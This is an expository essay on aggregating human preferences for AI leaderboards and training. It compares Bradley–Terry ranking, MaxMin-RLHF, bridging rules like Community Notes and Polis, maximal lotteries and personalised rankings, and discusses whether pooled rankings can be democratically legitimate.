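The chatbot would write the speech under the first two targets and refuse under the third. All three percentages could come from perfect samples, so better sampling can't settle which one to use.

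The wording of the question can matter just as much. About three quarters of Harris voters and 80% of Trump voters would tolerate speech that offends religion. But FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article by the think tank's executive director, reports that in every country surveyed, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs. A company could get opposite answers from a US panel depending on whether it asked what people should be allowed to say or what its chatbot should write.

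A company could also set up a separate panel in each country. The chatbot would then write the speech for people in the first country and refuse everyone in the second, including the 30% who would approve it.

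## Changing how votes are combined

Quotas and weights can make an evaluator pool match the population, but Bradley–Terry fitting still ranks answers roughly by Borda count. Even a perfectly representative pool can therefore produce a top three that 40% of people dislike. To prevent that, a platform has to change how it combines the votes.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could judge a model by how well it serves the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take this idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which compares outcomes by the welfare of whoever fares worst. They train a language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

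(lowest R_u over all groups u) − β × distance from the starting model

R_u is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives to the language model's answers. The method doesn't require anyone to say which group they belong to:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each evaluator to the reward model that best predicts her judgements, retrain the reward models on their evaluators' judgements, and repeat until the assignments settle.
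3. Calculate the average reward each group gets from the language model's current answers.
4. Adjust the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, then return to step 3.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated evaluators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a review can satisfy both groups. A single answer can't satisfy both people who want it to argue for keeping the death penalty and people who want it to argue for abolishing it.

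A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2. GPT-4 simulated three pairs of evaluator groups with different preferences. It also compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the starting model's answers. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Training method | Win rate by group A's preferences | Win rate by group B's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, ten A-evaluators for each B-evaluator | 55.0% | 45.4% |
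| Ordinary RLHF, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

When group B was heavily outnumbered, ordinary RLHF left it worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups. But Chakraborty and colleagues learned the separate reward models from a pool they describe as evenly divided, so the second row is probably the fairer comparison, and group B gains only about 4 points in that row. A win rate based on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain that small could be chance, and no human judged any of these answers.

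The rule's main weakness is that a group's size doesn't affect the result. For example, suppose answer X is worth 1 and answer Y is worth 0.4 to each of 999 people, while X is worth 0.30 and Y is worth 0.35 to one other person. The lowest value is 0.30 under X and 0.35 under Y, so the rule chooses Y. Each of the 999 people loses 0.6 so that one person gains 0.05. A tiny group that dislikes almost everything could in effect veto any answer it dislikes slightly more than the alternative.

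A lone objector has a veto only if the method treats her as a group. If the developer allows only two groups, the method will probably assign her to a larger one, and her objection will have almost no effect. With 50 groups, there could be 50 vetoes. A minimum group size would limit the problem, but the developer would have to choose it.

The rewards also need a common scale. Adding the same amount to all of one group's rewards wouldn't change any predicted votes, but it could change which group counts as worst off. Developers can impose a scale, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, but a group that was already content would then look neglected because it had little to gain.

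*MPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, criticizes MaxMin-RLHF for requiring several reward models and computationally intensive reinforcement learning, and argues that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### Requiring agreement across divides

A bridging rule favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest version, max-min agreement, which ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. An answer that 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans approve of would beat one that 95% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of, however many Democrats were in the pool.

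Community Notes, the system of user corrections on X mentioned earlier, looks for this kind of agreement without asking about anyone's politics. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then fits this model to all the ratings:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The baseline μ is the same for every rating, i_u is rater u's general leniency, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness score. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a hidden scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when the factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

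*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains why this favours agreement. If people with different viewpoints rate a note differently, the fit gives the note a large viewpoint factor and a small helpfulness score. If they all like it, a high helpfulness score explains the ratings best. The fit also penalises large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so approval is attributed to shared viewpoint where possible. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the system labels a note helpful if its helpfulness score, i_n, is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it is at most −0.08. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

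In the example below, μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient. Right-leaning raters have a viewpoint factor of +1, and left-leaning raters have a factor of −1. Nine tenths of the raters lean right.

| Note | i_n | f_n | Rating from the right | Rating from the left | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a date | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Attacks a left-wing policy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

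The partisan note wins on average rating because the right dominates the pool. But it falls short of 0.40, so only the correction passes.

A lopsided pool can still influence the result, because the ratings alone don't determine where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. If right-leaning raters were at +0.2 and left-leaning raters at −1.8, a helpfulness score of 0.70 would predict the same ratings for the partisan note, which would then exceed the threshold. The penalty on raters' viewpoint factors pulls zero towards the larger group, while the penalty on helpfulness scores pulls it back. X would still stop this note, because it also requires a note's viewpoint factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

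*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the rule works in practice. It refits the basic model to 212.9 million ratings. X had published only 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes in the data, and the rule approved the smallest share on the subjects where people disagree most. The share was 7.4% for notes about elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza, compared with 27.2% for scams and fraud.

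Some of those notes may have deserved to fail. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the feature's original name, prioritizes keeping out poor notes over finding every good one. That makes sense for corrections, because X can show a post without a note. But a chatbot has to give some reply when a user asks about immigration, even if no reply would pass the algorithm's test.

One viewpoint scale may also be too few. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second scale improved predictions of ratings they had left out of the fit, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused the least disagreement on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second scale to the model wouldn't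 by itself get the most divisive of these notes published, because their helpfulness scores were low with one scale or two. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or just one.

The system also does not solve unequal participation. A small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos warn that these people may determine the shape of the viewpoint scale for everyone else. Small communities, meanwhile, have too few ratings. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published only 7.76% of them. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the global rate.

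Polis, an open-source tool for large online discussions, uses a different bridging rule. Participants propose short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns and gives each statement a group-informed consensus score:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Because the rule multiplies the groups' approval rates, strong support in one group can't make up for near-unanimous rejection in another. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, but they have an odd side effect, as this example with two groups shows:

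| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to both groups | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Popular mainly with A | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.38 |
| Nobody has voted on it | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 0.25 |
| Divisive | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.18 |

A statement nobody has read ranks above one that 55% of voters support. Requiring a minimum number of votes from each group would fix this. Community Notes has the opposite problem, because its penalties keep a note's score near zero until enough people have rated it.

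In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 US adults cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules for a chatbot. The organisers kept the rules with high group-informed consensus, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles for training a model. That model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and scored about as well on tests of language and maths. The two models' answers were politically similar.

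The last result fits the common objection that bridging favors bland items. Two opposing camps can easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, but that agreement gives little guidance on how it should answer questions about abortion. Bridging can also reject a true statement because one camp doesn't accept it. Still, an answer that both sides find fair is worth having, and Hall's finding that Democrats and Republicans both prefer unslanted answers suggests that such answers often exist.

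Both systems need many people to rate the same items, while most Arena voters write their own prompts and see answers that nobody else will judge. Arena could assign helpfulness scores and viewpoint factors to models rather than to individual answers. But Arena's voters ask about politics so rarely that the viewpoint factors would probably reflect some other difference, such as a preference for long or short answers.

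### Giving every large group a place near the top

A leaderboard doesn't have to find one model that suits everyone, because most readers can try several. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask whether each large group can find a model it likes near the top. They borrow a condition called local stability from the theory of electing committees. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k,

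share of users who prefer it to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

and a ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k.

In their example of a polarised crowd, 60% of people rank the options from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry top three is a, b and c, but the 40% prefer f to all three, which exceeds the limit of a third. Moving f up to second or third place fixes this. The condition applies to any set of users large enough to exceed the limit, so nobody has to identify the groups in advance.

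Larger groups of like-minded people are guaranteed a higher place for their favourite. A group that makes up 40% of users must have its favourite in the top three, a 20% group in the top six and a 5% group in the top 21. Small groups therefore have no veto, and their favourite may be far down the ranking.

To find such a ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues first choose a few models that satisfy as many users as possible. They then set those users aside, choose more models for the remaining users, and repeat. The guarantee they prove is much weaker than the ideal condition. For a list of k models, the share of users who prefer an excluded model to every model on the list is at most about 16/k, which guarantees nothing when the list has 16 models or fewer. For a ranking built from successively larger lists, the best guarantee is four times weaker.

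The method did far better in tests than the proof guarantees. In the simulation described earlier, which grouped users by what they ask about rather than by politics, both new ranking methods satisfied the condition for lists of every length. The Bradley–Terry ranking could break it for the top five, and also for the top four when users within each group had very similar tastes.

To use this method, Arena would have to change how it collects votes, linking each person's votes and choosing the next pair of models partly from that person's earlier answers. The number of comparisons each person must make grows roughly in line with the length of the list, but early Arena users averaged fewer than three votes. Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that a person always ranks the models in the same order, though they acknowledge that real preferences may vary with the prompt.

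Local stability guarantees less than proportional representation usually does. A united 40% of users might expect four places in a top ten, but the condition guarantees them only one. It also places no restriction on first place, because a successful objection to the leader would need more than 100% of users. A ranking that put f first and a second would satisfy it, although 60% of users like f least. The condition is also useful only for lists. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the top rate of income tax sees only one answer, so a good answer in third place doesn't help her.

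### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability instead of a rank. It chooses the probabilities so that an option drawn from the lottery does at least as well as any rival on average:

Σ p_i × M_ij ≥ 0 for every option j

Here p_i is option i's probability and M_ij is its margin over option j, the share of people who prefer i minus the share who prefer j. John von Neumann's work on game theory shows that such probabilities always exist, even when majority preferences form a cycle.

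If x beats y by 20 percentage points, y beats z by 60 and z beats x by 40, a maximal lottery chooses x half the time, y a third of the time and z a sixth of the time. Its average margin against x is (1/3) × (−20) + (1/6) × 40, or zero, and its average margins against y and z are also zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that a developer can approximate a maximal lottery by training a language model to produce answers that people prefer, on average, to those of any competing model. This training compares two models' answers directly instead of using the usual reward score.

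The rule avoids several of Borda's faults. If an option is copied exactly, the copy and the original split the original's chance of winning, and every other option's chance stays the same, so a company can't gain by adding many near-identical models to a leaderboard. An option that beats every other by majority vote always wins. In the colour example with five people, the lottery therefore picks blue, which three of the five like best.

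But that also means the lottery isn't random when a minority most needs it to be. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery gives that answer every time, and the remaining 49% have no influence. A different rule, which draws one voter at random and follows her preference, would give a group of 40% its way 40% of the time.

A small change in who is in the pool can also greatly change a lottery's probabilities. In the earlier example from Khalaf and colleagues, where English and Spanish speakers judge three models, model 1 has a probability of 100% if English speakers cast 51% of the votes. If they cast 49%, its probability falls to about 50% and model 3's rises from zero to nearly 50%.

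The proposed remedy is a robust lottery, which does as well as possible under the least favourable mix of groups within a distance ρ of the observed mix. If ρ is 0, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. If ρ is 0.1, up to a tenth of the total weight can move between groups, so a group with 1% of the votes could count for as much as 11%. If ρ is 1, any group can count for everything, which brings back the veto. A moderate ρ therefore protects small groups without giving any of them complete control.

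Khalaf and colleagues tested this on votes they hadn't used to calculate the lotteries. They divided LMArena's voters by the language of their prompts and HUMAINE's by ethnic group. In both datasets, increasing ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. On LMArena's data, the ordinary lottery put nearly all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over several models. Increasing ρ from 0 to 1 also reduced the drop in win rate between the old and new votes from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

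The groups in these tests may not be the ones that matter most. Petrova and colleagues found that HUMAINE's ethnic groups disagreed less about models than its age groups did, and neither test of the lotteries divided voters by politics. The evidence of disagreement on LMArena is clearer for some models than others. For the five most disputed pairs of models, there was a 42% to 47% chance that two voters from different language groups came from groups that preferred different models. Disagreement over a typical pair must be lower.

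It is also unclear how a company should use the probabilities. A leaderboard could list every model with a positive probability as a joint winner. A chatbot that used them to choose its answers might argue for higher taxes to one user and against them to the next purely by chance, which may be fair on average but isn't what either user asked for.

### Giving up the single ranking

If people want different things, a platform could stop trying to give them all the same ranking. Arena already publishes separate rankings for some kinds of task. Users could also set their own weights, so that a model's score becomes

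score = Σ (weight of category c × the model's win rate in category c)

with weights that add up to 1. Jung and colleagues built an interface for this, which they presented at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It sorts Arena's prompts into 8 broad categories, 53 narrower ones and 400 detailed topics. A user picks the topics that matter to her, can double their weight, and sees the ranking change. She can also read the prompts behind each score.

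They tried it with ten practitioners, including AI engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer. In a 45-minute session, each chose one of ten models for a particular purpose, such as a customer service chatbot. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model but found Gemini Pro did better in the categories relevant to their work. Another saw that Kimi had won every comparison in a maths education category but ignored the result because there were so few votes. Participants came to treat the ranking as an aid to their own judgement, which is probably how people should use any leaderboard.

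The study shows that people can use the interface, but not that it helps them choose better models. More importantly for contested questions, the weights apply to prompts, not evaluators. If left-leaning voters cast most of the votes on political history, a user who gives that category all the weight gets a ranking based mostly on those voters' judgements. Jung and colleagues warn that user-defined rankings aren't necessarily more reliable or fair, and that an organisation may choose weights that reflect its own biases.

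A platform with more data about its voters could also let users weight evaluators. Someone might ask for a ranking based on voters over 55, or on equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. But rankings based on smaller groups are less precise. If 1,000 votes on a pair of models are split equally among ten groups, the margin of error for the win rate is about 10 percentage points within each group, compared with 3 for the whole pool.

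Gârbacea goes further, arguing that models should learn each user's preferences. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, pooled training favours directness, while a personalised model can give each person the style they prefer. Gârbacea suggests that this helps minorities without making the majority worse off. She cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a test that includes tasks such as writing in a particular user's style.

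That argument works well for matters of taste, but less well for contested questions, where each side often thinks it would be wrong to give anyone the other side's answer. A person who considers abortion murder sees harm in a chatbot telling her neighbour that it is a right. A model's ability to imitate someone's writing is also weak evidence about whether it should adopt her politics.

The other worry is that people will hear only their own side. A personalised chatbot could shield them from opposing views more thoroughly than a news feed, because it explains and summarises information as well as selecting it. Gârbacea acknowledges this danger and adds that a system might gradually steer users' preferences to suit its owner. She also cites evidence that pooled models can suppress disagreement. After prolonged use of a language model, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested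 questions rose by nearly 70%.

Her answer is bounded personalisation. A model could freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail to the user, but facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. On political and moral topics, she would allow personalisation only if users could see and change what the system had learned about them, and if it kept showing them other views. This is a sensible compromise for style, but on politics someone still has to decide which claims count as facts and which views everyone should see. People disagree about those decisions too, so the company would need a way to pool their judgements about the limits.

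### Six rules applied to one disagreement

These rules are easy to compare with Bradley–Terry fitting on Haghtalab and colleagues' polarised crowd. The table shows each method's result for the crowd's 60–40 split and for a 99–1 split between the same two orders. For MaxMin, each step down a person's ranking lowers her utility by the same amount. For bridging, the table uses max-min agreement, and each person approves of her top four models.

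| Rule | 60–40 split | 99–1 split | What the rule treats as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | a, b, c, d, e, f | a, b, c, d, e, f | Every comparison counts equally |
| MaxMin | An even mix of c and d, or of a and f | The same | Nobody's group does worse than it has to |
| Bridging | c and d tie for first | The same | Winners need support from both sides |
| Local stability | a in the top two, f in the top three | a in the top two, f anywhere | Large groups each get a place |
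| Maximal lottery | Always a | Always a | No rival should beat the winner on average |
| Separate rankings | Each group gets its own order | The same | People get what they prefer |

MaxMin rates a compromise and a coin toss between the extremes equally here, because both give each group the same average. Bridging never selects the extremes, but its result depends on how many models people approve of. If they approved of only their top three, no model would have support from both groups, so none would pass.

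Small errors in the pool also affect the rules differently. If the true split is 51–49 in favour of f, but slight over-representation of a's supporters makes it look like 51–49 in favour of a, the Bradley–Terry order is exactly backwards and the maximal lottery always picks the wrong model. Under local stability, a and f only swap guarantees, so both still appear in the top three. The results of MaxMin, bridging and separate rankings don't change, because they don't depend on which group is larger.

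## Whether an aggregate ranking can be legitimate

Each of these rules is fair in one sense and unfair in another, and no calculation can show which sense matters most. Somebody has to choose a rule, and people who lose under it can ask why they should accept the result. A procedure is legitimate if it has the standing to settle a matter for people who disagree with the outcome. Legitimacy is different from accuracy, since a court can have the authority to decide a case and still get it wrong, and guessing the right verdict doesn't give a passer-by that authority.

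The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes three kinds of authority a state might have. In the weakest, the state is morally justified in imposing its decisions. In a stronger one, citizens also have a duty to obey. In the strongest, they owe that duty to the state, which has a right to rule. Nobody has a duty to obey a leaderboard or believe a chatbot, so only the weakest kind is relevant here. A company still needs some justification for letting pooled judgements decide what its system tells everyone.

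The case against pooled rankings has three premises:

1. Rankings shape how widely used AI systems answer contested questions.
2. Influence of that kind needs a procedure that people who disagree with the result could accept.
3. Pooling gives frequent participants extra influence and outvotes persistent minorities, groups that lose on issue after issue because their views differ stably from the majority's.

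If all three are true, companies shouldn't use pooled rankings to settle contested questions. Strictly, this follows only if the losers also have good reason to reject the procedure, since most people who vote for a losing candidate still accept the election.

### How much a ranking can impose

Jung and colleagues state that leaderboards guide which models companies choose and shape how the public sees the models' quality. That is plausible, but they offer it as background and didn't measure it.

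The objection that a leaderboard works like a consumer review is mostly right about general leaderboards, especially since so few of Arena's votes concern political disputes. Someone who doesn't share the reviewers' tastes can ignore them and use a different chatbot. But the person who reads the ranking isn't always the one who has to use the model. A school might pick a model from the top of a leaderboard for its pupils.

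Training a model on pooled votes leaves people with less choice than a leaderboard does. If two models on a leaderboard split the voters 51–49, the 49% can still use the second-placed model. But a single model trained on the same votes may give the majority's answer almost every time, as in the earlier example, so users who would have preferred the other answer may never see it.

They can still try another company's chatbot, and The Washington Post's test found large political differences between chatbots. But switching helps only if some company offers the answer they want, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found less variety among 21 models than among the people surveyed.

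Users can also ask the same chatbot for a different point of view, within safety limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains hard rules, which users can't change, and defaults, which they can. But OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that "the defaults of a model are powerful". Someone who doesn't realise that a default reflects a disputed choice has no reason to ask for an alternative. The first premise is therefore more convincing for training than for leaderboards, and most convincing for hard rules.

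### Why a company might need a fair procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to identify the one true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if such a theory exists, people would continue to disagree about it, and a developer who built it in would be imposing one group's beliefs on everyone else.

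Christiano explains why disagreement might require giving everyone an equal say. A society should advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves, and everyone's judgement is fallible and biased. If a few people decide for the rest, the rest can't see that they are being treated as equals, even if the few mean well. An equal vote is a form of equality that everyone can see. Christiano calls this principle public equality.

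This argument doesn't apply neatly to chatbots. Christiano explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) that equal votes are especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes. His main example is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Many modern states are common worlds because their citizens depend on the same laws, courts and schools, whereas a chatbot's users around the world share much less.

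Voters can also have very unequal stakes in a particular question. An asylum seeker has far more at stake in how a chatbot describes asylum law than someone who asks out of curiosity. Christiano doesn't claim that democratic decisions require a common world, so equal votes might still be appropriate, but a company would need a further argument for them. Letting people vote as often as they like wouldn't solve the problem, because the most frequent voters aren't necessarily the people with the most at stake.

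A company could reply that it may choose its own product's values, just as a newspaper chooses its editorial line. When critics objected to OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Altman meant that adults should be free to choose. But OpenAI was not elected to choose everyone's default answers on abortion either.

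The newspaper comparison works best for a company that openly states its editorial line, as Gab does for its conservative chatbot Arya, because such a company doesn't claim to speak for anyone else. The comparison is weaker when a company presents its chatbot as neutral, or presents a ranking as the choice of a global community, because it then relies on the authority of people who may not have taken part.

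A different objection is that good results matter more than fair procedures. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, argue that power over other people is justified only if it protects their interests or rights. On this view, a company should have doctors train its chatbot instead of a representative panel if the doctors would make its medical advice safer. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar system for elections, giving every adult at least one vote and more educated people several.

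This objection succeeds when someone can check the results, as with drug doses or arithmetic. But on contested questions, people disagree about which results are good. Someone who thinks a higher top rate of income tax is unjust will grade the same answer differently from someone who thinks it is overdue, so the company can't work out whose grades to use just by aiming to maximise quality. Giving experts more votes has another drawback, which the philosopher David Estlund calls the demographic objection. Any test of expertise is likely to select people from similar backgrounds, who may share biases.

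The second premise also needs to specify more precisely what people must be able to accept. On one view, they must be able to accept the reasons behind the answer itself. John Rawls argued that laws should rest on principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. A chatbot that followed this idea would avoid taking controversial moral positions.

Christiano objects that restraint is also an imposition. Someone who believes that abortion is murder won't see a balanced summary as neutral, because it treats as open a question that she considers settled. Her opponents may feel the same way. Any approach would impose on someone unless everyone agreed completely, which isn't going to happen.

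Asking people to accept the procedure is more realistic, though they may disagree about that too. A vote on which pooling rule to use would need its own pooling rule, and so on without end. Public equality stops this regress by requiring an equal say, which everyone can recognise. This requirement rules out counting one person's 500 votes 500 times, but it doesn't settle whether a company should use Borda, a bridging rule or a maximal lottery, since each can give everyone's judgements the same weight.

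### Frequent voters and permanent losers

Someone could defend Arena by pointing out that anyone may vote. Governments take office after low-turnout elections, and people who stayed home can't complain that they had no chance to take part.

However, an election gives each voter one vote. In the earlier example with A-users and B-users, unequal turnout raised group A's influence from 50% to 60%, and repeat voting then raised it to 81.8%. Only the first increase resembles what happens in a low-turnout election. Voters also know what they are voting for, while someone who picks the clearer of two answers on Arena may not realise that a company could use her choice to train a model that discusses immigration with other people.

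Researchers have criticised calling these projects "democratic". According to sarin and Bao, in *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, most of these projects ask people only to rate or rank answers. Contributors don't deliberate, and they usually have little control over how companies use their data. Adding contributors would make the pool more inclusive, but it would also mean more unpaid work for the companies' benefit. These criticisms undermine the claim that contributors govern the systems they help to build, though the ratings can still be useful evidence of what people like.

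Persistent minorities would remain a problem even if everyone voted exactly once on each question. Suppose 100 people vote on 20 questions, and each question splits them 60–40. In one population, people's sides change at random from question to question, so each person wins about 12 times. The chance that a particular person loses all 20 votes is about one in 90 million. In a second population, the same 40 people lose every time. Both populations produce the same totals on every question, but in the second, the outcomes would have been the same if those 40 people had not voted.

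Christiano's own theory has trouble with this case. Majority rule seems necessary for treating people as equals because it doesn't favour any option in advance, whereas a unanimity rule favours the status quo. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that majority rule can produce persistent minorities, which seem incompatible with public equality. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, the political theorist Abizadeh argues that majority rule ultimately conflicts with political equality. People in a persistent minority have as many votes as anyone else, but less power, because power also depends on how many others vote the same way.

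A model can be much less useful to someone whose preferences are in the minority on several matters at once. Gârbacea describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and style of communication, and so gets a model that suits her on none of them. If 40% of people were in the minority on each matter, the share in the minority on all three would be 6.4% if the preferences were unrelated and 40% if the same people were in the minority each time.

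A minority that repeatedly loses can reasonably call this unfair on contested questions, where its members could know all the facts and still disagree. But a chatbot doesn't owe a share of its answers to people who believe that the Earth is flat, even though they will lose every vote on its shape.

It is also a weaker complaint than one against a legislature. Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority if it knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights, and a chatbot's default answer about income tax is far from violating such rights. The complaint would be stronger if a widely used chatbot treated one group's views on religion, family and immigration as strange whenever they came up. Unlike a legislature, a company can often avoid creating permanent losers, because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer.

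### Whether the majority is likely to be right

A different defence of pooling is that large groups tend to find the right answer. The French mathematician Condorcet gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters, n. If each voter has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is

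Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, this chance rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if p = 0.51 | Majority is right if p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
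| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

People who are each barely better than a coin toss can be quite reliable as a group, but if each is barely worse, the group becomes more likely to be wrong as it grows.

The result depends heavily on voters being right or wrong independently of one another. Suppose a shared bias, such as trust in the same misleading source, lowers everyone's chance of being right to 45% on four questions out of ten, while on the other six it is 55%. The average voter is right 51% of the time. But 1,001 voters will almost always get the six right and the four wrong, so the majority is right about 60% of the time, instead of the 74% expected if their votes were independent. Adding more voters can't raise this above 60%. In real elections, voters also get information from separate sources and have ideological biases, which makes the theorem hard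 to apply.

Another problem is that most people on Arena write their own questions, so a particular question about abortion may get only one vote. Thousands of people vote on each model, so the theorem might support a claim about which model is generally better at arithmetic, but it doesn't support a claim that the winning answer on abortion is correct.

If a contested question has no right answer, an evaluator's chance of being right has no meaning, and a majority shows only which answer is more popular. Some philosophers think moral questions do have right answers. Even if such answers exist, applying Condorcet's jury theorem requires evidence that the average evaluator is right more than half the time. Each side of the abortion debate believes the other is wrong, so they won't agree on what would count as evidence.

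The theorem would also give the minority too strong a reason to defer to the majority. Suppose 1,001 people, each with a 51% chance of being right, split 601 to 400. If neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (0.51/0.49)^201, or about 3,100 to 1. Anyone in the minority who accepted the assumptions should change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to basing democratic authority on the theorem, because doing so leaves no room for a loyal opposition. Opponents of abortion don't abandon their view after seeing a poll, and this isn't irrational, because they have good reason to doubt that the assumptions hold.

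### What a representative sample would leave unsettled

A perfect sample would remove self-selection and unequal participation, but its majority could still be unjust. Suppose 70% of a representative panel wanted a chatbot to withhold voting information from members of an unpopular religion. The result would accurately reflect public opinion, but the company should still refuse. Christiano argues that if a legislature bars even one innocent citizen from voting, for just an election or two, that decision has no authority because it denies the equality that gave the legislature its authority.

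Somebody must also decide whose views count before anyone can draw a sample. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that developers who base a system's ethics on society's views can't avoid deciding whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Each decision can change the result, and society's views can't settle any of them until someone has decided whose views those are. The earlier example of two countries with different attitudes to free speech showed how much the result depends on the target population alone.

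Preferences may also be the wrong thing to collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full content of people's values. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A librarian, for example, is expected to help readers find books she dislikes. A reader might prefer a librarian who flatters his opinions, but that doesn't show that librarians should flatter readers.

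This suggests asking evaluators what a chatbot's role should be instead of which answer they prefer. Someone might prefer an answer that argues for her side on immigration, but also think that a chatbot used by everyone should present both sides. Comparing two answers records her preference but not her view of the chatbot's role. People disagree about roles too, so developers would still need a way to combine their judgements, but those judgements would at least concern how the system should treat other people.

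A vote on general principles comes closer to this, but the majority still decides. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that in Collective Constitutional AI, the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who rejected them.

### Better voting rules or existing institutions

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use voting theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. One reason is that developers already use voting rules without examining them. An and Du note that many machine learning systems make collective choices implicitly, without explicitly examining the values involved.

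In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. The first of his five objections is that these calls rest on weak grounds. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* describes him as holding that existing political institutions should deal with the imbalances of power that AI creates. Parliaments and courts already have procedures for representing people, hearing objections and correcting mistakes, whereas a company's panel would have to develop its own.

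These positions conflict less than they appear to. Conitzer and colleagues mainly address how to combine feedback that developers are collecting anyway, and a company can't train on conflicting judgements without combining them somehow. Himmelreich questions how much authority the result has. A company's panel doesn't gain the authority of a parliament because the company chose carefully between Borda, a lottery and a bridging rule.

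Existing institutions have limits too. A legislature can ban chatbots from misleading people about where to vote, but it can't write every answer about taxes. Many people would also object if it tried, because the governing party could then shape how chatbots describe its opponents. For questions like these, a panel independent of both the company and the government may be better than either.

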